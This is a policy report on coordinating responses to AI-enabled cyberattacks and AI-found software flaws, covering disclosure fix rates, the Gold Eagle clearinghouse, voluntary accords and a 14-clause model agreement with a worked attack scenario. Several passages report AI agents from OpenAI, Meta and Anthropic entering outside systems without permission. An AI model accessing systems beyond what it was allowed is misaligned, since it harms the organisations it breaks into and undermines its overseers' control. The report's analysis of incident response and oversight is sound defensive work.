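### Thousands of reports, few fixes

Anthropic also reports flaws that its models find in other people's software and keeps a public ledger of them. In July, Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards on disclosure, counted 97 fixes for nearly 1,600 valid reports, or about 6 per cent (Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*). By November, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a fix rate of about 4 per cent. If the two counts cover the same kinds of report,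 reports more than tripled in four months while fixes little more than doubled.

At that pace, roughly 30 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than 13 years to clear the list. The true position is probably better, because many of the November reports were still recent and some fixes may be missing from the ledger. Moussouris noticed that part of it had not changed since 22 May. Even so, no plausible correction would raise the 4 per cent figure to a healthy level.

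This is consistent with Mosk's finding that Glasswing firms fixed flaws as quickly as before. Microsoft can assign paid engineers to a flaw in Windows, while many of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger are in software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic has kept its promise to search for flaws and report them, but the people who receive the reports never promised to fix a few thousand extra flaws a year, and most have no budget for it. Moussouris likewise writes that "bug identification was never the bottleneck".

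An agreement that counts reports will reward reporting flaws, which is easier than fixing them. Moussouris recommends recording the share of flaws fixed, the time taken to fix them and how often similar bugs return, starting before a programme begins to provide a baseline.

### Gold Eagle: the American clearinghouse

The US government responded to the flood of reports with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a body that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm and rank them, and help distribute fixes, with companies taking part voluntarily. The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury may still have formed it on time, since The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse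 for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating when it was announced.

The same order also comes close to the 2024 proposal on dangerous capabilities. It has agencies test how well models can hack, and invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before they release the most capable models to other trusted partners. The government can't require this access, because the order rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

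At the launch, the White House (2026) promised that Gold Eagle would receive and patch flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. It gave no number of flaws received or fixed and didn't name the participating companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, called the announcement "light on how it actually works".

CISA supplied some of the missing detail in August. Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Those that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs for CERT/CC. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA intends Gold Eagle to supplement companies' existing work on flaws. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should keep reporting active attacks through the existing channels. So if the archive company learns of a Ferry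 flaw from an attack on a hospital, telling Gold Eagle about the flaw doesn't count as reporting the attack.

Many specialists were sceptical when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed them a month after the launch:

- Gold Eagle can coordinate only the organisations that join. Moussouris pointed out that researchers elsewhere will keep searching the same code and writing directly to its maintainers.
- CERT/CC doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size, in her view, so reports could wait for weeks or months.
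- The Treasury leads it but has no experience of coordinating disclosure. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice.
- Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, saw no need for it at all. Congress had already given the job to CISA, and he would rather restore that agency's staff and partnerships.

Private efforts already overlap with Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, the security company Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. All three started within about a month of one another. Someone who finds a flaw in Ferry could now reasonably report it to the volunteers, CERT/CC, Gold Eagle or Akrites, so several people who find the same flaw might each report it to a different place. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hopes the organisers can agree on a flowchart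 of whom to tell in what order. They should, because the clearinghouses were meant to remove duplicate reports and will otherwise create more of them.

The most serious worry, which Moussouris also raises about Gold Eagle, is that attackers could breach a central store of unfixed flaws. Suppose 1,000 projects each keep five secret flaws and each has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year. Attackers would obtain about 50 flaws a year on average. A central store with copies of all 5,000 and the same 1 per cent chance would add another 50 on average, but the pattern would be worse because a single breach would expose all 5,000 at once. A store this valuable would also attract far more capable intruders than Ferry does. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by deleting technical details as soon as the maintainer has them.

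There is also a reasonable case for the clearinghouse, and Moussouris makes part of it herself. If it confirmed findings, combined duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected, maintainers would lose less time to bad reports. Lorenc thought the concern about false reports was becoming outdated because organisations had learned to use the models better, but he saw an important role for government in telling people what to do about a flaw. Government agencies, unlike most private coordinators, know which industries foreign hackers are trying to break into, and could use this knowledge to help developers decide what to fix first.

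They should be careful about giving everyone the same order of priority because, as Moussouris notes, a hospital, a bank and a federal agency run different systems and would lose different things. For Ferry's users, a list of affected products and a way to protect each one would be more useful than a national ranking.

Company participation may matter more than any of this. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, called it one of the biggest challenges. Companies hesitate partly for legal reasons. Wiley Rein advises them to check whether the 2015 information-sharing act covers what they send and, if the act might lapse, to look for protection in the terms of participation. The government could remove this doubt by writing confidentiality into those terms before the act next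 expires on 11 December.

### Public pledges and their deadlines

The other agreements of 2026 are mostly public statements of intent. On 27 August, more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for a "global surge" in cyber defence. According to *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026), the signers asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. They asked governments to coordinate across borders and pay for protection where essential services lack money or staff. They asked AI companies to provide access to models, funding and training, and to keep autonomous systems traceable and accountable.

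OpenAI could have acted on that last request immediately. When it signed the letter, it had known for about two weeks that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, but it took another two weeks to tell the agency. The delay didn't break the letter's terms, which set no deadline for notices and don't define accountability, so the pledge does very little for victims.

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor what their models can do and stop them from entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee both.

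Three signers had recently disclosed cases of the behaviour the first layer is meant to prevent. Besides OpenAI, Meta had reported that a model reached beyond its test environment, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Accord focuses on preventing such incidents and contains little about what a company owes the victim afterwards.

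The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signers had already adopted several of the measures. Keeping to those measures therefore won't show that the Accord changed anything.

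The outside audits are a better test because they now have a deadline. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four central goals of the Accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". The six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is too early to say whether the companies have kept to the Accord. By February, anyone will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but not whether the auditor sees enough to be useful.

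Trump announced the task force on 4 October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups, and it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. Axios had already reported in May that CISA was playing a secondary role in the response to Mythos.

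CISA still helps to run Gold Eagle and took part in the response to the PHP flaws later in October. But it isn't on the task force, so the officials who negotiate with AI companies aren't the ones who warn hospitals. In an emergency, a developer might call the task force, which it meets regularly, and the task force would have to pass the warning on to CISA, which has fewer staff than before. The task force could avoid this extra step by giving CISA a seat, or at least by naming one number for all urgent reports.

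The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, comes closest to a joint response agreement because its signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents. They include six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An attack that used Google's Gemini on servers in Ohio would therefore fall outside it. The call is also less than a month old, so it is too early to judge whether its signers have kept to it.

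### Designs that make sharing last

The Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum-sharing rule deals directly with companies that gain by keeping quiet, like those in the example. A member that contributes nothing stops receiving what the others share, and it feels the loss soon because members share continuously. Daniel reports that established sharers carried on despite the uncertainty over the 2015 act, which fits this, although the alliance's members are security companies whose products improve with every piece of intelligence they receive.

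Members can meet a minimum contribution with material of little value, so the organisers have to judge quality as well as quantity. A company can also send a thousand malicious addresses a week while hiding that its own agents broke into somebody's server. The rule therefore works much better for collecting routine intelligence about outside attackers than for getting companies to disclose incidents they caused.

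Mutual assistance agreements among electricity companies are easier to check than promises to share warnings. A company that asks for five engineers can see whether they arrive, but it can't see a warning that another company decided not to send. The companies also face similar dangers, so each has reason to help today in case it needs help next year. AI developers could promise help that is just as visible, such as ten specialists on call or free use of a model for a hospital's investigation. This works less well between a developer and a volunteer project such as Ferry, which can't help in return, so someone has to pay for the help.

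Glasswing and Xen's early-notice list both give their members something valuable. A developer could go further and make access to its strongest security model depend on results, such as how quickly a company fixes confirmed flaws. Open-source maintainers would need an exemption or, better, funding, because the condition would otherwise exclude the projects with the most unfixed flaws. Making reports cheaper would also help. In the example, a short form and agreed legal terms would cut the cost of a report from $10,000 to $2,000, and the sender's own benefit would then justify reporting without any threat of expulsion. Expulsion, the Linux kernel's remedy for broken secrecy, works best when members expect to deal with each other again.

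None of these designs would reliably make a developer report break-ins by its own agents, so somebody else must be able to see the records. The auditors that the Accord's six signers have to hire by 31 December could do this if the companies let them. An auditor could take a random sample of the past year's serious alerts and check whether staff examined each one and whether the affected organisation received a notice. If a company had left 20 of 200 such cases unreported, an auditor who examined 30 at random would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, well above the 35 per cent needed in the example.

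## What should an agreement say, clause by clause?

An auditor can check a promise only if it states a duty and a deadline. The model agreement below sets out duties and deadlines in 14 clauses. Words in italics are choices left to the parties, each with a suggested starting value. The table separates what organisations already do from what is only proposed.

| Clause | Precedent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
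| 1. Scope and parties | The Linux kernel's lists of everyone who knows of a processor flaw | AI developers and model hosts as parties |
| 2. Triggers | CISA's incident ratings for federal agencies | Levels based on who knows of the flaw |
| 3. Contacts | ICANN's security contacts at national registries | Unannounced test calls |
| 4. Reports | The one-hour federal deadline; the European deadlines of 24 and 72 hours | A direct call to each victim |
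| 5. Marking and AI tools | The Traffic Light Protocol | A list of approved AI services |
| 6. Embargo | Limits of 14 to 90 days; Vultron's rule that the shortest proposal wins | A review after each duplicate report; a notice written in advance |
| 7. Decisions | FIRST's lead coordinator | A default for deadlocks |
| 8. AI developers and hosts | Anthropic's notices to victims in 2025 | Almost everything else |
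| 9. Governments | Microsoft's shorter notice for companies that must report flaws | A written promise to use reports only for defence |
| 10. Support for maintainers | Donations under Project Glasswing | A standing duty on companies that get early notice |
| 11. Outsiders | The emails to operators after Heartbleed | A duty to scan, and to write twice |
| 12. Legal status | The Linux kernel's memorandum | A short contract for large companies only |
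| 13. Exercises and review | The Cyber Safety Review Board | A reviewer chosen before any incident |
| 14. Entry, breach and exit | Xen's public applications; the Cyber Threat Alliance's loss of access | Penalties that remove benefits but leave duties in place |

### Who joins, and what starts a case

> **1. Scope and parties.** This agreement covers attacks in which an AI system may have done much of the work, and serious flaws that AI has found. Maintainers, vendors, AI developers, companies that host AI models, national response teams and *large operators* may join. For each case, the coordinator invites only the parties it needs.

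An agreement limited to AI-enabled attacks should apply as soon as AI involvement is suspected, because victims often can't tell at first whether AI was used. The parties lose little if the suspicion proves wrong. They should include companies that host AI models as well as those that develop them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the hosts "inference providers" and recommends that governments require both groups to secure the systems they control. The agreement should cover only incident response, which the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes from routine information sharing and from formal reports to authorities. An agreement covering all three would take much longer to negotiate.

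> **2. Triggers.** Level 1 applies when a party has found a serious flaw and there is no sign that anyone hostile knows of it. Level 2 applies when someone hostile has used the flaw, its details have leaked, or a developer's AI agent has entered any system, including the developer's own, without permission. Level 3 applies when attackers have entered *three* organisations or *one* essential service. Any party may declare a level, but only the coordinator may lower it.

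On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a test that was using the Artifactory store to get into other machines, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face. With a written trigger, the decision whether to stop the test would not have been left to whoever was on call. Governments have the same problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which senior officials had no agreed thresholds and spent their time debating what they were facing.

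If anyone can declare an emergency, there will be false alarms, and the same few experts will have to handle them. Level 1 should therefore require work only during office hours.

> **3. Contacts.** Each party lists a telephone number answered at any hour by someone with authority to act, and names a deputy. The coordinator calls every number without warning *four times a year*. Volunteer projects may list the coordinator's number as their own.

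An agreement should name a contact and a deputy for each party. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat in a mailbox for public tips for nearly 36 hours. Suppose a case needs six parties, each answers nine calls in ten, and missed calls have no shared cause. The chance that all six answer is 53 per cent, or 94 per cent if each has an equally reliable deputy. Medium-sized companies will object to the cost of keeping staff on call, but several could share a paid answering service with instructions on whom to wake.

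### What the parties tell one another

> **4. Reports.** Within *one hour* of judging an attack likely, a party tells the coordinator what it has seen and whether the attack is continuing. Within *24 hours*, it telephones every organisation it believes the attackers entered or were about to enter, and sends the addresses, times and account names involved. Within *three days*, it sends a description of the flaw, the affected products and a first timeline. Each report separates what the party has confirmed, what it suspects and what it has not checked.

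Parties should share the technical traces early because these let another party recognise its own part in an incident. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI learned that the hostname of its Artifactory server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face had found that name by the 17th and passed it on, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents three days sooner.

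A report written in an hour is likely to contain mistakes, and lawyers will object to this. The three headings make the mistakes less harmful by showing the victim what not to rely on.

> **5. Marking and AI tools.** Every message carries a Traffic Light label and an expiry date. Until publication, the parties use a private case name and leave out CVE identifiers. They may put case material only into AI services *on an agreed list*. A listed service doesn't train on this material, deletes it within *seven days*, and has no access to the web or to unrelated files.

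Maintainers may need the strongest available model in the middle of the night, and a list of approved AI services soon goes out of date. The coordinator should therefore be able to add a service within an hour. A stricter group could allow only models that run on the parties' own computers.

### Secrecy and decisions

> **6. Embargo.** Secrecy begins with the report to the maintainer and lasts up to *30 days* for a serious flaw. If the parties want different dates, the earliest applies. The coordinator reconsiders the date within *12 hours* of a duplicate report, an attack, a leak, a stalled repair or a public change that reveals the flaw. If someone hostile probably knows of the flaw, secrecy ends, with a delay of at most *12 hours* so that victims can shut intruders out. From the first day, the coordinator keeps a notice ready with advice users can follow without a fix.

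At the higher of the two rediscovery rates assumed earlier, others would find about an eighth of flaws within 30 days and a third within 90. Vendors will object that 30 days is too short for hardware and for products with long testing cycles. The parties can name such products in the agreement and set longer limits for them, to avoid arguing about it during a case.

The PHP leak shows why the notice should exist from the start. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an embargo that broke in several places on 20 October. An anonymous post on a discussion site came down, but screenshots of it kept circulating. The security company watchTowr then confirmed the flaws and posted both identifiers, writing that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". The rumours were right about the flaws' severity but wrong about most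 of the details. People kept recommending one PHP setting as the fix, while nobody mentioned the temporary protection that worked.

Less than four hours before the fix came out, Helme (2026) published three protective steps for others to copy in *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*. Operators wanted reliable advice that day, and an official notice could have given them these steps the evening before. A notice prepared in advance can leak, so the coordinator should hold the only copy. Members who see a leak should report it instead of confirming it in public, and the coordinator should answer it publicly within two hours.

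> **7. Decisions.** A coordinator that sells neither the affected software nor AI models leads the case, and a second one in another time zone can take over. Maintainers decide what goes into the fix. The coordinator decides whom to tell and when to publish, after allowing *four hours* for objections, or *one hour* if nobody knows who the next victims are. If the coordinator does not decide in time, the parties publish the protective advice and withhold the technical details for another *48 hours*.

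A default clause, which applies when the parties can't agree, prevents a deadlock from delaying disclosure indefinitely. PHP's security team needed consensus and failed to reach it for two years. But the clause takes power from the volunteers who are responsible for the software, so some will refuse to sign. The parties could give maintainers a veto over who gets early notice, as OpenAI's process does, provided the veto ends when an attack begins.

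### What AI developers and governments owe

> **8. AI developers and hosts.** When asked, a developer searches its customers' accounts and its own training and test runs, and answers within *six hours*, even if it is still searching. A person examines every serious alert within *three days*. The developer stops deleting relevant records as soon as it suspects an attack, and keeps the record of the incident for *five years*. It warns known targets before or when it closes the attackers' accounts. The police may ask in writing for a delay of up to *12 hours*. If the developer's own agents broke in, it stops them, lets the victim's investigators read their logs and pays the victim's reasonable costs. A company that hosts another developer's model has the same duties for the accounts it runs.

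*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence before anyone interprets it. The proposal is at an early stage and invites criticism, but OpenAI's experience supports it. The agents had stored stolen material in an account on an outside service. OpenAI preserved those files, found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted Hugging Face. If staff had deleted the files to contain the damage, they might not have learned that Hugging Face was a victim.

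The strongest objection to the five-year period concerns customers' privacy, so the period should cover only the record of the incident. The developer should delete unrelated conversations once it has sorted them. Five years is the minimum in the European code of practice for AI developers, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The code requires updates to the authorities every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the parties could send victims the same updates with little extra work.

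The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists the choice between watching attackers and stopping them among nine matters that an organisation's policy should settle beforehand. The twelve-hour delay for the police is a compromise, and a group that includes hospitals may prefer no delay.

> **9. Governments.** A national team uses what it learns only for defence and doesn't pass it to anyone who conducts espionage or attacks. It discloses any law that could force it to break this promise. A team that can't make the promise receives the names of victims in its country and the protective advice, but no technical details before publication. If nobody has exploited a flaw, that team learns of it *six hours* before the public does. Each team reports within *24 hours* what it has done with the information.

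No outsider can verify the first sentence, which is a serious weakness. The parties can reduce the risk by giving a government a working exploit only when its team needs one to test a defence. The last sentence is easier to check, and CISA's AI playbook (2025) offers some precedent by setting out what the agency does when it receives information. Companies will also ask whether regulators may use a first notice to fine them. Unless governments promise that they won't, companies will have lawyers rewrite every notice before sending it.

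### Maintainers, small operators and countries outside the agreement

> **10. Support for maintainers.** Companies that receive early notice pay into a common fund every year, in proportion to their revenue. During a case, they also lend engineers, whom the maintainer chooses and directs. Companies cannot buy a place on the early-notice list. The coordinator exempts small organisations.

Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, attributes the PHP emergency to long-standing technical debt, which emergency funding comes too late to prevent. AI companies' existing offers only partly meet the need for earlier funding. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Open-source maintainers are eligible, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence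 for water utilities and community banks* points out that none of it is cash. Volunteers can use free credits to check a fix, but not to cover their living expenses.

If 50 companies paid an average of $20,000 a year, the fund would have $1 million, enough to pay about six engineers at an assumed $150,000 each. Some companies will choose not to join and will install the fixes for free. The fund can continue without them because early notice is worth more than $20,000 to a large hosting company.

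> **11. Outsiders.** After each release, the coordinator scans the internet for vulnerable systems, sends each operator a list of its vulnerable systems, and follows up after *seven days*. National teams send the warning to countries outside the agreement when it is published. Every notice explains how to find the software, where to get the fix and how to check that it worked.

Operators were dealing with these questions on the day of the PHP release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Most small operators will never join an agreement, so the parties have to reach them without their help. Scanning can look like the start of an attack, and some countries may forbid it. The coordinator should publish the addresses it scans from and identify only the software version. The parties must also decide whether to give earlier warning to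 countries outside the agreement that have many users. If a national team from one of these countries makes the same written promise as the members, there is little reason to treat it differently.

### Legal force, review and membership

> **12. Legal status.** This document states the parties' intentions and creates no enforceable rights. AI developers and companies with more than *500 employees* also sign a short contract on confidentiality, preserved records and victims' costs. Nothing here delays any report the law requires. Each party authorises the others to test its software on their own machines, with or without AI. If the US information-sharing act lapses, the parties continue to exchange *technical facts without personal data*.

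Requiring everyone to sign a contract would exclude volunteers, while a memorandum alone would leave victims with no claim to the costs they were promised. AI developers may refuse to sign the contract, but governments have some leverage because they are large customers. Officials in the exercises by Shamir and colleagues saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers, and a government could also require its AI suppliers to sign.

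The permission to test software addresses a gap in American law. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI protects researchers who use AI in their work. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model". A developer planning for such attacks may block an honest researcher whose requests resemble an attacker's. Written permission from the software's owner would be useful evidence that the research is legitimate.

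> **13. Exercises and review.** The parties hold *two* exercises a year and publish the results. Within *60 days* after a serious case ends, they publish a joint timeline. A reviewer they chose in advance checks the timeline against their records.

Companies will worry that a victim's lawyers could use the timeline against them. The reviewer could leave out names but must keep the times, because without them nobody can judge whether the parties met their deadlines.

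> **14. Entry, breach and exit.** Organisations apply to join between cases, and the coordinator publishes its reasons for each decision. A party that leaks a secret or hides an incident loses early notice and shared intelligence for *one year*. Under the contract, a developer that gives notice late also owes the victim more. A party may leave with *90 days'* notice but must finish its open cases.

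If the group expelled an AI developer for hiding a break-in, the next victim would lose its right to ask that developer for help. The penalty should therefore remove a member's benefits but not its duty to help others. Three members with no stake in the case should decide whether the member broke the agreement, although it may be hard to find three in a small industry.

### The first 72 hours of an attack

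Suppose two volunteers maintain Plover, a free library that opens compressed files. A Dutch company uses it in a mail filter, and an Australian company uses it in backup software. Attackers direct an AI agent running on a hosted model to find a flaw in Plover and break into organisations by emailing them a file that exploits it. The mail filter opens the file automatically, so the recipient doesn't have to.

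A Dutch water utility notices strange commands on its mail filter at 10 p.m. on Saturday in Amsterdam, which is 8 a.m. on Sunday in Sydney. The utility, the volunteers, both companies, the AI developer and both national teams have signed the agreement.

| Hour | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The utility judges an attack likely and telephones the coordinator, who declares level 3 because water is an essential service | Triggers; contacts |
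| 1 | The coordinator sends the addresses and commands to the mail company, the AI developer and the Dutch team, under a private case name | Reports; marking |
| 3 | The AI developer acknowledges the message, stops deleting records and starts searching | AI developers |
| 5 | The mail company traces the break-in to Plover; the coordinator wakes a volunteer and brings in the backup company and the Australian team | Scope; contacts |
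| 7 | The developer finds the attackers' account and the names of nine more targets | AI developers |
| 9 | The developer has reached six targets by telephone and the national teams the other three; it closes the account | Reports; AI developers |
| 10 | The coordinator proposes a public warning; the mail company wants five days of silence | Decisions |
| 14 | The coordinator publishes advice to stop both products from opening compressed files | Embargo; decisions |
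| 26 | The mail company files its European early warning, three hours before the deadline, without technical details | Legal status |
| 34 | The volunteers and two borrowed engineers finish a fix, but an approved AI service finds a way around it | Support; AI tools |
| 44 | A second version passes the tests; someone posts the flaw's details online | Embargo |
| 46 | Plover and the mail company release their fixes; the backup company repeats its advice | Embargo |
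| 58 | The backup company releases its fix | Embargo |
| 60 | A scan finds 2,100 of 6,000 mail filters still vulnerable, and the coordinator emails their operators | Outsiders |
| 72 | Known victims receive a fuller report, and the parties start the joint timeline | Reports; review |

At hour 7, the developer faces its hardest decision, which is when to close the account. Closing it immediately may prompt the attackers to rush to use whatever access they already have before anyone has warned the nine targets, but waiting for a complete picture lets the agent keep working. The developer allows two hours for calls and then closes the account. Closing it at hour 9 would have been right even if the three targets that had not answered had still been unreachable, because two national teams were also looking for them.

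At hour 10, the mail company reasonably objects that the advice will point other criminals towards Plover. But the original attackers already have an exploit, and operators can protect themselves by changing one setting. The coordinator gives the utility the four hours allowed for objections to disconnect its filter, then overrules the company. When the details leak 30 hours later, operators who followed the advice are safe without a fix.

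The Australian team belongs to an intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. If it can't make the promise in the clause on governments, it doesn't receive the exploit. It still receives the names of Australian targets at hour 7, because somebody has to call them. Withholding the exploit doesn't harm the victims in this case.

The fix arrives unusually quickly here. If it had taken ten days, the order of events in the first 14 hours would matter even more, because the warning would be the only protection for over a week.

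### The same attack with an open-weight model

Now suppose the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. Nothing changes until the AI developer searches its records.

| Decision | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the attackers, hour 7 | Account and nine further targets found | No match in customers' accounts or in the developer's own runs |
| Stop the AI agent, hour 9 | The developer closes the account | Nobody can, unless the attackers rent machines from a host that has signed |
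| Warn the victims | Nine calls, then public advice at hour 14 | Public advice at hour 8 |
| Watch for new attacks | The developer looks for similar requests | Only decoy servers and operators' logs can help |
| Pay the utility's costs | The attackers are to blame, but the developer gives evidence and staff time | The utility depends on its insurer or the state |

The public warning has to come six hours earlier because nobody can telephone victims they can't identify. The coordinator proposes it at hour 7, as soon as the developer reports that it has found nothing, and allows one hour for objections. The water utility must then disconnect its filter at once and may lose some chance to learn what the intruder was doing, but that loss is acceptable when thousands of other filters are exposed.

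The developer's negative answer is still useful, but it doesn't prove that the attackers used an open-weight model. They could be customers of a developer or host that hasn't signed the agreement. The coordinator should ask non-members too, while planning as if no one will find an account to close.

AI companies, or any other party, can also run a popular open-weight model on Plover's code to see how quickly it finds the flaw. If the model finds it in an afternoon, other attackers probably could too, so the parties should release each fix as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the backup company. The same model can test the fix for gaps. None of this stops the first group of attackers, so the borrowed engineers become more valuable than the developer's investigators.

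### Testing an agreement before it is needed

The US government has held two exercises on AI incidents. In the first, a four-hour session that CISA led in Virginia in June 2024, companies and agencies worked through how they would share information during a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. CISA kept the scenario secret, which is normal practice, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the AI playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The parties to an agreement should likewise test their draft in an exercise before signing it. But they should publish the scenario afterwards, so that another group can repeat the exercise and compare results.

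The European exercises of 2026 came closer to the Plover case. Shamir and colleagues ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the cabinet's own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight competitor appeared, and the officials lost whatever influence they had over the developer.

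Besides the missing thresholds, the exercises exposed several problems that the clauses address:

- Governments had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Preserved logs and a reviewer would give them something to check it against.
- National agencies didn't know how exposed their essential services were, so they couldn't decide whom to help first. The coordinator could do a first scan before any emergency.
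- Practical instructions for the most exposed organisations proved more useful than broad warnings or silence.
- International negotiations were too slow for the crisis, which is a good reason to agree on terms beforehand.

Officials also hesitated to act against a company that the state had funded, because that meant admitting a failure. A national team should therefore not coordinate a case that involves a developer its government has backed. These exercises are good evidence of what officials find difficult but weaker evidence for any remedy, because the officials discussed solutions but had no ready agreement to try.

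Such a trial would be fairly cheap. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different AI crisis, ran the same scenario four times. The parties could run theirs with eight groups, giving the draft agreement to four chosen at random. If those four published a warning in 12 hours on average and the others took 30, that would be some evidence that the agreement helps, though eight groups are too few to detect a small difference.

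The exercise scenario should include realistic failures, such as an error in the first report, a coordinator who can't be reached for three hours, or a leak of the flaw before the fix is ready. One round should use an open-weight model. At least the first telephone calls should be real and unannounced, because calling people who are already gathered in a meeting room doesn't test whether they can be reached.

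Real cases can supply the other measurements. The open letter of August 2026, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks security companies to measure how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. It sets no targets. Rob Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, argues that business customers must enforce these measures by asking suppliers about them. This could work for a bank choosing between security companies, but not for a hospital with only one possible archive supplier. An agreement can define the measures for everyone:

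| Measure | How to count it | In the Plover example | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | From the coordinator's first message until someone with authority replies | 2 hours for the AI developer | Send automatic replies |
| Time to a protective rule | From the first report until operators can use advice or a filter that blocks the attack | 14 hours | Publish a rule that blocks very little |
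| Share of systems patched | Machines visible on the internet, not organisations | 65 per cent of mail filters 14 hours after the fix | Count only customers with automatic updates |
| Leaks per case | Disclosures before the agreed release, with the number of recipients | 1 | Call a leak an independent discovery |
| Failed fixes | Fixes that need another repair within 60 days | Unknown at hour 72 | Stop looking |

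The coordinator should measure performance, since every party has a reason to overstate its own. It should publish the median and the slowest result, because an average can hide both. If five parties acknowledge a message after 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 36 hours, the average is 7.8 hours, which is not close to any party's actual time. The median of one hour shows that most responded well, and the slowest result shows which contact needs attention.

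The parties should treat leak counts with even more caution. A coordinator with long lists of recipients will look careless beside one with short lists, even if its members are equally reliable. A clean record also proves little at first. If the chance of a leak were 26 per cent per case, a coordinator would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through ten cases without one. For the first few years, the parties will learn more from unannounced calls, because they can make hundreds of them, than from leak counts.
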